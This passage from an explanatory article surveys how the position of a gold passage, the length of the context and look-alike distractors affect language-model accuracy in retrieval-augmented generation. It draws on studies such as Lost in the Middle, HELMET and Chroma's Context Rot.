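# Position and distraction effects in long retrieved contexts, and the methods used against them

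## How a language model reads retrieved passages

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is and adding one of them to the text. It can answer a factual question from information stored in its parameters during training, or from documents that a developer or another program has added to its input. Supplying documents has become the standard way to tie its answers to a source.

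A language model can answer incorrectly even when it is given the right document. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and twenty short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. Changing only the position of that passage changed one model's accuracy by 22 percentage points. Accuracy can also fall because the surrounding text is longer, or because it contains something that looks like an answer but isn't one. Deleting text, reordering passages and changing how the model encodes position act on different causes, so the right remedy depends on the cause.

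Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, and its context window is the most tokens it can take. The standard version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues tested, had a window of about 4,000 tokens.

### From question to prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from a collection and placing them in the model's context so that it answers from them. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. People usually use RAG because models make up plausible answers, have never processed a company's private files or a patient's records, and have no knowledge from after their training date (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

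Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The system scored each passage by the inner product of the two vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, and kept the k passages with the highest scores. Older retrievers such as BM25 instead score a passage by counting the question's words in it, giving rare words more weight. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the retrieval system answered 44.5% correctly. The best model in the comparison that worked without passages answered 36.6% correctly, though it had 11 billion parameters and Lewis and colleagues' answering model had 400 million.

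Liu and colleagues use the query "who got the first nobel prize in physics" as an illustration. The retriever returns passages from Wikipedia articles, including "Asian Americans in science and technology", "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", "Scientist", "Norwegian Americans" and "Maria Goeppert Mayer". The program then builds a prompt that begins with an instruction to answer only from the search results and a warning that some may be irrelevant. The numbered passages follow, and the question comes last. The model should continue with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

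The list of laureates is the gold passage, the one that contains the answer. Every other passage is a distractor. The passage on Goeppert Mayer is a hard negative, a more misleading kind of distractor, because she won the prize in question but was not its first winner.

Suppose the retriever ranks the list of laureates fourth. If it passes on the top k passages, the model doesn't receive the list with k = 3, receives it with four distractors at k = 5, and receives it with nineteen at k = 20. Recall@k measures whether the relevant passages are in the top k, and precision@k is the share of the top k that is relevant. Raising k never lowers recall, but once the gold passage is included, each further distractor lowers precision. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) reports recall@40 on Natural Questions of 0.90 for e5, a neural retriever, and 0.73 for BM25. Fetching more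 passages can therefore help, but the retriever picks distractors that resemble the question, and a better retriever picks closer look-alikes. When Jin and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B-Chat, a Google model, on these passages, its accuracy stayed below recall at every k, so for some questions the model answered wrongly even though the answer was in the context.

### Attention

What connects the question to Röntgen's name inside the model is attention, the central operation of the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this network design, and most language models use it. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each one the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the comparisons into weights, and adds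 up the values in proportion to those weights. In symbols, with vectors of d entries,

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token i and $w_i$ its weight. The function on the right is the softmax.

In a small example with invented numbers, the vectors have four entries, so the divisor is 2. The query at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer, is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys of three earlier tokens are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Röntgen", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "Mayer" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "the". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, which gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 11.11 gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The value vector of "Röntgen" therefore gets about two thirds of the weight in the result.

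Softmax weights always sum to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Adding ten tokens that score 0, like "the", lowers the weight on "Röntgen" from 0.665 to 0.35. If the ten tokens score 1, like "Mayer", it drops to 0.19. This gives some reason to expect extra text to reduce accuracy, and text that resembles the answer to reduce it more. It doesn't prove that real models fail this way, because a trained network can produce much larger gaps between scores. If "Röntgen" had scored 10, adding ten tokens that score 0 would have barely changed its weight.

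Every layer runs several of these operations in parallel, eight in the original design. Each one is called an attention head and has its own learned way of deriving queries, keys and values, so one head may link a pronoun to a name while another follows sentence structure. The layer then combines the heads' outputs.

Most language models also apply a causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those tokens get no weight. Suppose the three tokens are in the order "Röntgen", "the", "Mayer", and the network is updating "the" with the same query as before. "Mayer" gets no weight, and "Röntgen" and "the" get 0.88 and 0.12.

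Liu and colleagues' prompt puts the question after the passages, so the mask prevents the model from using the question when it processes them. Likewise, if the list of laureates comes before the passage about Goeppert Mayer, the model can use the list when it processes that passage, but it cannot use the passage when it processes the list.

Apart from the mask, nothing in the softmax formula depends on where a token stands. Shuffle the earlier tokens and, as far as the formula goes, each keeps its weight. The network needs position from somewhere else, and the common source is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed and which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe as a core component of modern transformers. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats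 a pair as an arrow in the plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. If φ is the angle between the two arrows before the rotation, the pair adds

$$|q|\,|k|\,\cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\,\theta\big)$$

to the dot product. Only the distance m − n appears. Move both tokens 500 places along and the score stays the same. Each pair has its own θ, and these run from about one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of one, so some pairs separate neighbours while others barely change across thousands of tokens. Su and colleagues count it as a useful property that the link between two tokens tends to weaken with distance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, suspect the same property of contributing to the position effect.

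After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Run over an existing text, these probabilities measure how predictable the text is. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, define perplexity as one over the probability that the model gives the text, with the Nth root taken for a text of N tokens so that long and short texts compare fairly. For two tokens that is

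$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}}$$

If a model gives "Nobel" a probability of 0.1 and then "Prize" 0.9, the perplexity of "Nobel Prize" is 1/√0.09, or about 3.3. If the second word is instead "sandwich", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 100. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, since another model would give different probabilities. Several methods for shortening prompts use it to choose which tokens to delete, on the reasoning that a token the model could have predicted carries little information.

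### Three effects that arrive together

The position effect is a change in accuracy caused only by moving the gold passage within the context. The length effect is a fall in accuracy caused by adding text while keeping the gold passage in the context. The distractor effect is the further fall caused by the content of the added text, compared with adding the same amount of unrelated text.

In practice they come as a bundle. A developer who raises k from ten to twenty roughly doubles the context, from about 1,480 tokens to 2,950 in Liu and colleagues' set-up. The same change brings in ten more look-alikes. And a gold passage that stood tenth and last now stands in the middle. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo, over 2,655 questions, show how easily one effect passes for another:

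| Passages in the context | Place of the gold passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st | 76.8% |
| 10 | 10th | 62.4% |
| 20 | 1st | 75.8% |
| 20 | 10th | 53.8% |
| 20 | 20th | 63.2% |

When the gold passage was in tenth place, adding ten distractors after it lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Most of the drop came from the change in the passage's relative position, from the end of the shorter context to the middle of the longer one, where the 2023 models tended to do worst. Length alone made little difference. When the gold passage was last in both contexts, the model did slightly better with twenty passages than with ten, and when it was first, the model did only one point worse with twenty.

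These runs don't separate the effects of length and distraction, because Liu and colleagues took the added passages from the retriever's top results. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using 270 questions about long documents. It posed each question with its source document alone, with the source plus documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with the source plus documents of similar length drawn from other questions. A seeded random draw set the source's position, which was the same for every model. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 76.3% with the source alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added and 70.7% with four on the same topic. By the definitions above, that is a length effect of 1.5 points and a distractor effect of 4.1. The split is rough because each figure comes from a single run and the same-topic contexts were about 6% longer at the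 median.

Researchers judge a model's accuracy with retrieved passages against two baselines. Closed-book accuracy is its score from memory, with no passages, and oracle accuracy is its score with only the gold passage. On Liu and colleagues' questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% closed-book and 88.3% oracle. Models can often answer benchmark questions from memory, so a score with passages reflects both reading and memory. Lewis and colleagues' much smaller system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which none of the retrieved passages held the answer.

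The position gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy when the gold passage (the one containing the answer) is in the best position and when it is in the worst. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap with twenty passages was 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0. Liu and colleagues tested five of the twenty positions, so the true gap may be a little larger. At the worst position tested, the model was less accurate than with no passages (closed-book).

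A model with a small gap can still score well below its oracle accuracy, though. Claude-1.3, an Anthropic model from the same test, had a gap of only 4.2 points with twenty passages, but even its best score, 60.1%, was 16 points short of its oracle accuracy. Moving the gold passage could not have recovered those points.

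## The effect of position

The experiment that found GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap has become the usual template for measuring the position effect. Later researchers often kept even its number of passages and the five positions where it placed the gold passage, so the details of its design affect their results too.

### The U-shaped curve

Liu and colleagues used the 2,655 questions in Natural Questions whose annotated answer is a Wikipedia paragraph, not a list or a table. That paragraph was the gold passage. To find distractors, they ran a neural retriever over Wikipedia, split into passages of at most 100 tokens, and took the highest-scoring passages that contained none of the accepted answers. Each context held 10, 20 or 30 passages, one of them gold. The distractors were in order of decreasing relevance, and only the gold passage changed position between runs. An output counted as correct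 if it contained any accepted answer.

Accuracy with 20 passages, in percent, depended on the place of the gold passage as follows:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

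GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a U-shaped curve, high at both ends and low in the middle. Liu and colleagues call the advantage of the start primacy bias and the advantage of the end recency bias. They compare the curve to the serial-position effect in psychology, where people who memorise a list recall its first and last items best. The U is lopsided, with accuracy 12.6 points higher in first place than in last. LongChat-13B, a model with public weights, barely has a U, since its accuracy recovers by only 2.5 points at the end. The curves of MPT-30B-Instruct, another public model, and Claude-1.3 are shallow. Even in the original experiment, "lost in the middle" describes GPT-3.5-Turbo much better than the other three models.

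GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap grew from 15.6 points with 10 passages to 22.0 with 20. With 30 passages, which only the version with a 16,000-token window could take, the gap was 22.9. That version scored 56.0% closed-book, and with 30 passages it scored lower than that at five of the seven positions tested. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model would have done better at those positions without the passages. Part of the shortfall may come from the prompt, which tells the model to answer only from the search results and so discourages it from using what it remembers.

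A larger context window barely changed accuracy. With 20 passages, the standard and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo differed by at most 0.3 points wherever the answer appeared, and the standard and 100,000-token versions of Claude-1.3 differed by at most 0.2. Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 500 of the questions, and it was more accurate than the other models but still did worst when the answer was in the middle.

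Liu and colleagues checked three features of their set-up that could have produced the U-shaped curve by accident. First, some questions are ambiguous. For "what nfl team does robert griffin iii play for", the accepted answer is "currently a free agent", but the Wikipedia copy has him at the Baltimore Ravens. Leaving out ambiguous questions made little difference to the results. Second, models might have learned from their training data that search results are sorted by relevance, and so rely more on the first ones. When the distractors were shuffled and the prompt stated that their order was random, accuracy fell slightly at the very start and rose slightly in the middle and at the end, but the curve remained U-shaped. That expectation therefore explains at most a small part of the advantage of the first position. Finally, they replaced the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia passages.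 Every model became more accurate, but accuracy still depended on position.

### Looking up a key

Question answering requires a model both to find a passage and to understand it. To test finding alone, Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Keys and values were random strings of letters and digits, so the task required exact matching but no knowledge of language. The lists had 75, 140 or 300 pairs, which came to about 3,800, 7,000 and 14,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 500 examples of each length.

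Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the right key-value pair was in the middle of the list, and with 300 pairs GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at the worst position was 45.6%. With 140 pairs, LongChat-13B tended to write a program for looking up the key instead of giving the value when the right pair was at the start of the list. A drop in accuracy at one position can therefore happen because the model misunderstood the task, even when it could have found the information.

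Claude-1.3 could find an exact match anywhere in 15,000 tokens, but in question answering with 20 passages, its accuracy was always at least 16 points below its oracle accuracy. This loss probably came from difficulty choosing among similar passages.

### Three attempts to flatten the curve

The causal mask prevents a model from using a final question while it processes the passages, so Liu and colleagues put the question (or the key) both before and after the data. On the lookup task, every model became nearly perfect at all three lengths, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had scored 45.6% at its worst position, reached 100%. On the question-answering task, accuracy rose slightly when the gold passage was first and fell slightly when it was elsewhere. The mask therefore explains much of the failure to look up a key, but the effect of position on question answering must have some other source.

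Encoder-decoder models avoid the mask in another way. Their encoder processes the whole input without one before the decoder starts to write. Flan-UL2, whose encoder was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, had a gap of only 1.9 points on contexts within that length, but the dip in the middle appeared on longer ones. Flan-T5-XXL, which was trained on 512 tokens, also lost more in the middle as the contexts grew. Liu and colleagues suggest that processing each passage together with later ones helps the encoder judge which passages matter. That may be right, but these models still developed the dip once the input exceeded their training length, so removing the mask isn't enough to prevent it.

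The third possible cause was instruction tuning, the extra training on instructions and good responses that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The base version of MPT-30B, before this training, also had a U-shaped curve, with a larger gap of nearly 10 points against about 4 for the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning was considered because the instruction usually comes first in such data, which might teach a model to give more weight to the start.

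### How general the pattern is

Model size changes the shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues ran the 20-passage test on Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 7B models did better when the answer was near the end of the context, but gained almost nothing when it was near the start. The 13B and 70B models had a U-shaped curve. Fine-tuning as a chat assistant cut the 13B model's gap between its best and worst positions from 20 points to 10, but barely changed the 70B model's curve. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found only a recency bias because they tested models with fewer than a billion parameters.

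Apart from the key lookups, these experiments used contexts of at most a few thousand tokens. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 128K tokens, running 59 models at five context lengths from 8K up. The questions came from Natural Questions and two similar sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. As in the original experiment, a retriever chose the distractors, so all of them were hard negatives. They placed the gold passage at six evenly spaced depths and also ran a key-lookup test built the same way.

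In these longer contexts the U-shaped curve mostly disappeared. The models generally did best when the gold passage was near the end and worse when it was in the middle or earlier. Some, including Llama-3 and Llama-3.2, kept an advantage at the beginning. But in long inputs accuracy was often higher in the middle than at the start, the opposite of GPT-3.5-Turbo's results with 20 passages. Yen and colleagues used 600 examples per question set, apparently 100 for each depth. At an accuracy of 60%, a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 5 points, so any single curve is imprecise. The pattern is convincing mainly because it recurs across many models and several tasks.

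For anyone ordering passages by importance, putting the best one first was the obvious choice with GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, but with a 2024 model and a nearly full 128K window, the first position was often among the worst.

### Questions that need several passages

A multi-hop question requires information from more than one passage. For example, to say where a film's director was born, a model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the director's birthplace. Position is more complicated for these questions, because the gold passages each have a place in the context and also a distance from each other.

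Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested questions that need two, three or four passages out of 20. Because two gold passages can occupy 190 pairs of positions and four can occupy 4,845 sets, they tested only five arrangements with the gold passages side by side and three or four with distractors between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on the two-passage questions in the MuSiQue dataset also followed a U shape, with 56.2% when the gold passages were in positions 1 and 2, 41.2% in positions 10 and 11, and 52.7% in positions 19 and 20.

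Their results on HotpotQA, with 3,703 two-passage questions, make it possible to estimate the effect of distance separately. Accuracy is in percent:

| Places of the two gold passages | GPT-3.5-Turbo | MPT-7B-8K-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.7 | 51.9 |
| 5 and 6 | 71.1 | 45.1 |
| 10 and 11 | 71.4 | 46.5 |
| 15 and 16 | 72.8 | 49.5 |
| 19 and 20 | 73.9 | 53.2 |
| 1 and 5 | 73.8 | 41.6 |
| 5 and 10 | 70.0 | 38.5 |
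| 10 and 15 | 70.2 | 41.5 |
| 15 and 20 | 71.1 | 47.2 |

Baker and colleagues find that models score lower on average when the passages are separated than when they are adjacent. That comparison somewhat favors the adjacent arrangements, which include both ends of the context, where the models do best anyway. A better comparison sets each separated pair against the two adjacent pairs in the same parts of the context. For places 10 and 15, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 70.2%, 1.9 points below the average of its scores at 10–11 and 15–16 (72.1%). Across the four separated pairs, the drop ranges from 0.2 to 2.2 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 4.2 to 7.3 for MPT-7B. Distance between passages lowers accuracy, but for the stronger model it mattered less than their position in the context.

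The effect also varies a lot with the questions. On the four-passage questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 88.7% and 91.3% in all nine arrangements. A third model, a version of Llama-2-7B with extra training on longer contexts but no instruction tuning, showed the opposite pattern to the one Liu and colleagues had found for Llama-2-7B. On two-passage questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 27.3% with the gold passages in positions 1 and 2, 5.0% with them in positions 5 and 6, and 2.5% with them at the end. Its best score was below the 31.7% it got closed-book on the whole dataset, so it could barely do the task. Still, the result suggests that later training can move a model's advantage from one end of the context to the other.

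Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, went further and used ten pieces of evidence. In their clearest task, the model receives a table of people and has to list everyone from a certain country. Ten rows match, and the score is the share of them that the model returns. In one experiment, they kept the ten rows together and moved the block through 16 positions from the start of the context to the end. In the other, they varied the spacing in 16 steps, from adjacent rows to rows spread evenly over the whole context, and chose the starting point at random. All runs used contexts of about 32,000 tokens.

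Moving the block had little effect on the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 96% and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash never below 99.5%. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose members differ mainly in size, the effect was smaller in larger models. The lowest score at any position was 45.0% for the 7B model, 80.5% for the 14B and 92.5% for the 72B. Tian and colleagues describe the 7B model as a severe case of "lost in the middle", but its scores don't quite fit that pattern. It scored over 90% from the second position to the ninth, which covers the first half of the middle, and did worst about two thirds of the way through.

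Spacing the rows out hurt every model. GPT-4o-mini found all ten rows when they were adjacent, 84.5% of them at the second-closest spacing, and 80.0% when they were spread over the whole context. With L tokens of context and ten rows, the distance between neighbouring rows at step l is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{L}{9} \times \frac{l-1}{15}$$

At 32,000 tokens, the rows are about 240 tokens apart at the second step and about 3,600 at the last. Most of GPT-4o-mini's loss came from the first 240 tokens of separation, and making the distance 15 times larger lowered its score by only a few more points. The loss seems to come less from distance than from having to search the table for scattered rows instead of copying one continuous block. Larger models' scores also fell. Qwen2.5-72B went from 100% with adjacent rows to 81.0% at the second step and 63.5% at its worst.

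Tian and colleagues also report swings of 20 to 30 points on a programming task in which the model has to find the relevant entries in a software manual. These results are less reliable because each score is based on only about 18 examples, since the benchmark's 7,040 examples are divided over three tasks, four lengths and 32 arrangements. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.6% at the seventh spacing, 68.9% at the ninth and 44.2% at the eleventh, and distance alone could not plausibly cause such a sharp rise and fall.

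Giving the request both before and after the table probably raised the models' scores. When the experimenters put it only at the end, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B did much worse. This agrees with the earlier finding that repeating the request helps most with lookup, since picking rows out of a table is closer to looking up a key than to answering a question from prose.

### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the 20-passage test on models from Alibaba, the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI. The smallest has 1.7 billion parameters and the largest, DeepSeek-V4, has 1.6 trillion. They took questions from MLQA, a question-answering dataset in several languages, used 500 questions per language, and placed the gold passage 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th. These are the position gaps, in percentage points, with the models answering without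 extended reasoning:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

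In English, every model but the smallest has a gap of 3.5 points or less. Gaps are larger in most of the other languages, especially for the two DeepSeek models in Arabic. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have a smaller position effect. That holds from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters but is less clear beyond that. Averaged over the four languages, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 have the same gap, 4.1 points, though DeepSeek-V4 is 200 times the size. GPT-5.2 has the lowest average, 2.2 points.

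Some of these gaps are close to what chance would produce. The gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so random variation pushes it up. Suppose a model had no position effect, but rearranging the passages made its answers to 50 of 500 questions right or wrong at random, with equal probability. The number of correct answers would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 questions, or 0.7 points, across positions. The average gap between the highest and lowest of five such scores would be 2.3 times that, or 1.6 points. On this rough estimate, much of GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English could be noise, but Qwen3-1.7B's 6.8-point gap is too large to be. Li and colleagues report that most models' curves still have a U shape, which noise would not keep producing, so a small effect probably remains.

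The test was also easier than the original because its distractors were random passages from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues used a retriever to choose passages that resembled the question. Random passages seldom share many words with the question, so the gold passage stands out. Twenty passages is also a short context for models like these. The difference between the 22.0 points of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 2.1 of GPT-5.2 therefore can't be treated as pure progress. Some of it surely is progress, since position also mattered little to the strongest models in the table-search test, at 32,000 tokens. Yen and colleagues combined long contexts with hard negatives, which is closer to what a retrieval system produces, and found a clear position effect, though in models from 2024 and earlier.

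Reasoning before answering also seems to reduce the gap. Its simplest form, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write out its steps first. When Baker and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo on MuSiQue's two-passage questions, accuracy rose in all nine arrangements, but the gap between the best and worst narrowed only from 18.1 points to 14.2.

Newer models have a thinking mode, in which they generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 on the 20-passage test with and without it, and the curves were flatter with it. They also tested reasoning on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option from A to D. A preference for certain option letters is a different problem from losing a passage in a long context, but reasoning helped some models there too. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the gap from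 15.3 points to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew from 1.6 to 3.4. Thinking mode also takes more computation and time per answer, which may rule it out for applications that need a quick reply.

To find out why thinking helped with the 20 passages, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more of the five positions with thinking than without. The standard mode failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 25 and missed the most relevant passage in 18. They found no clear reason for the other 22. These results explain why thinking raised accuracy better than they explain why it made accuracy vary less with position, because the 65 could include questions that the standard mode got wrong at every position.

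## The effect of length

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested whether a retrieval system's accuracy keeps rising as it passes more text to the model, as it would if extra text did no harm and the retriever kept finding answers. For each question, they gave models the top k Wikipedia passages from an ordinary retriever, whether or not any contained the answer. Raising k from 20 to 50 improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, although the retriever was still finding more answers. At roughly 150 tokens per passage, this gain required about 4,500 extra tokens per question.

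The result mixes two changes, because a larger k adds answers as well as text. If R is the share of questions for which the context contains the answer, A the model's accuracy on those questions and B its accuracy on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = R\,A + (1-R)\,B$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 passages include the answer to 80% of questions, and that a model gets 65% of those questions right and 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 56%. If 50 passages include the answer to 88% of questions and the other two rates stay the same, accuracy should rise to 59.6%. If it rises only to 57.5%, and the model still gets 20% right when the answer is missing, then its accuracy when the answer is present has fallen from 65% to 62.6%. A small overall gain can therefore hide a drop in accuracy on questions whose answer was retrieved. The longer context may not be the cause of that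 drop, because questions whose answer the retriever ranks 35th may be harder.

A cleaner test of length keeps the gold passage in the context and adds text around it. Liu and colleagues added a few thousand tokens this way in controlled runs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy barely fell as long as the gold passage stayed first or last. Later experiments added far more text.

### Chroma's needle tests

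The best-known of these experiments is *Context Rot*, which Chroma published in July 2025. Chroma sells a database for retrieving passages, so it profits if developers decide that a few well-chosen passages work better than a full context window. It published its code, so others can check the results.

Chroma started from Needle in a Haystack, a test that Kamradt released in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else, the haystack, and asks the model about the needle. Models had become nearly perfect at this test. Chroma suspected that it was too easy because the question and the needle usually share words, so it varied both the needle and the haystack.

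One haystack consisted of Paul Graham's essays, the other of research papers. For each, Chroma wrote one question and eight needles that all answered it but resembled it to different degrees. The question for the essays was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of the question and the needle, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Averaged over five embedding models, the similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the research-paper needles. The 18 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, answered each question at eight input lengths and with the needle at 11 depths.

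Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for needles that resembled the question less. The stronger models did well on even the least similar needles in short inputs, so those needles were not too hard by themselves. Chroma reports the direction of these changes but few accuracy figures, so its evidence shows that length affects accuracy more clearly than it shows by how much.

Chroma found no notable difference between the 11 depths. This fits the small position gaps of recent models, and it means that a model can be insensitive to position and still get worse as the context grows. A developer who moves a passage around and sees no change has tested only the effect of position, which is not enough to conclude that the model handles long contexts well.

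Two features of the design make it harder to attribute the decline to length alone. First, Chroma used YaRN to extend the Qwen models' context windows from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, which could explain part of their decline. Second, Chroma wrote the needles to blend in with writing advice, a common theme of Graham's essays, so a longer haystack contained more text on the needle's subject. Chroma checked that the ten most similar chunks of the haystack did not answer the question, but by the definitions used here, part of the effect of length is still a distractor effect.

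Chroma tested whether needles are harder to find in text on a similar topic by placing needles about writing and needles about research papers in both essays and research papers. In the essays, the research-paper needles were easier to find than the writing needles, and their average similarity to the essays was lower (0.368 against 0.529). In the research papers, the difference in accuracy was minimal, even though the similarities were further apart (0.654 for the research-paper needles and 0.394 for the writing needles). Chroma draws no general conclusion because it tested only two topics.

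### Distractors, shuffled sentences and chat histories

For its distractor test, Chroma chose a needle that models usually found at every length. In the essay version, the needle was a classmate's advice to write every week. The four distractors each changed a detail. One credited the advice to a professor, one reported the classmate's worst advice, one placed the classmate in high school, and one gave advice that the narrator no longer believed in.

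Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The loss grew with input length and differed between distractors. When the writing needle was placed among research papers, the high-school distractor lowered accuracy most. That distractor and the "worst advice" one also appeared most often in wrong answers. Claude models made up answers least often, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer. GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often. Each topic had only one needle tested with distractors, so the ranking of the four distractors may not hold for other questions.

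*UNREAL* (2026) reproduced the main finding with a different test, in which the relevant chunk was always in the context. It compared distractors picked by a retriever with the same number of random ones. The retrieved distractors lowered the score more, and the gap widened as the number of tokens grew.

All 18 models that Chroma tested did better when it shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left them in their original order. Chroma had expected a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. It suggests that the structure of a text affects how attention works over long inputs, but did not investigate the mechanism. The finding seems to rest on Chroma's runs alone, and it has little practical use because documents that a model must understand need to keep their sentence order. It does suggest that needle tests with haystacks made of random fragments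 may be easier than tests on real documents of the same length.

Chroma also ran a more realistic test with LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Chroma removed ambiguous items, which left 306 questions. The full chat histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and focused versions containing only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better with the focused version. Thinking mode raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

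The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. Asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, though it did. Declining to answer is less dangerous for a user than giving a wrong number, but both lower accuracy by the same amount.

LongMemEval fairly shows what a developer gains by selecting the right text, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of length because the full histories contain some passages that look relevant and many questions require combining several sessions. The focused prompts also come from human labels, which a real retriever doesn't have. *UNREAL* is closer to practice. On LOFT, a long-context benchmark, answers from selected chunks beat answers from the full context at every amount of selected text tested.

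In a last experiment, the models had to copy out a run of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same, such as "apple", except for one odd word, such as "apples". All models became less accurate as the text grew, and some began to produce words that were not in the input. Position did matter here, as the Claude and GPT models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the start. Since the output grew with the input, the decline reflects the difficulty of writing a long exact copy as well as that of reading a long input.

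### Needles that share no words with the question

In the softmax example with Röntgen's name, adding tokens reduced the weight of a token that scored slightly higher than they did, but hardly changed the weight of one that scored far higher. A word that appears in both the question and the needle can score that high, while a needle with only a related idea may score barely above the surrounding text.

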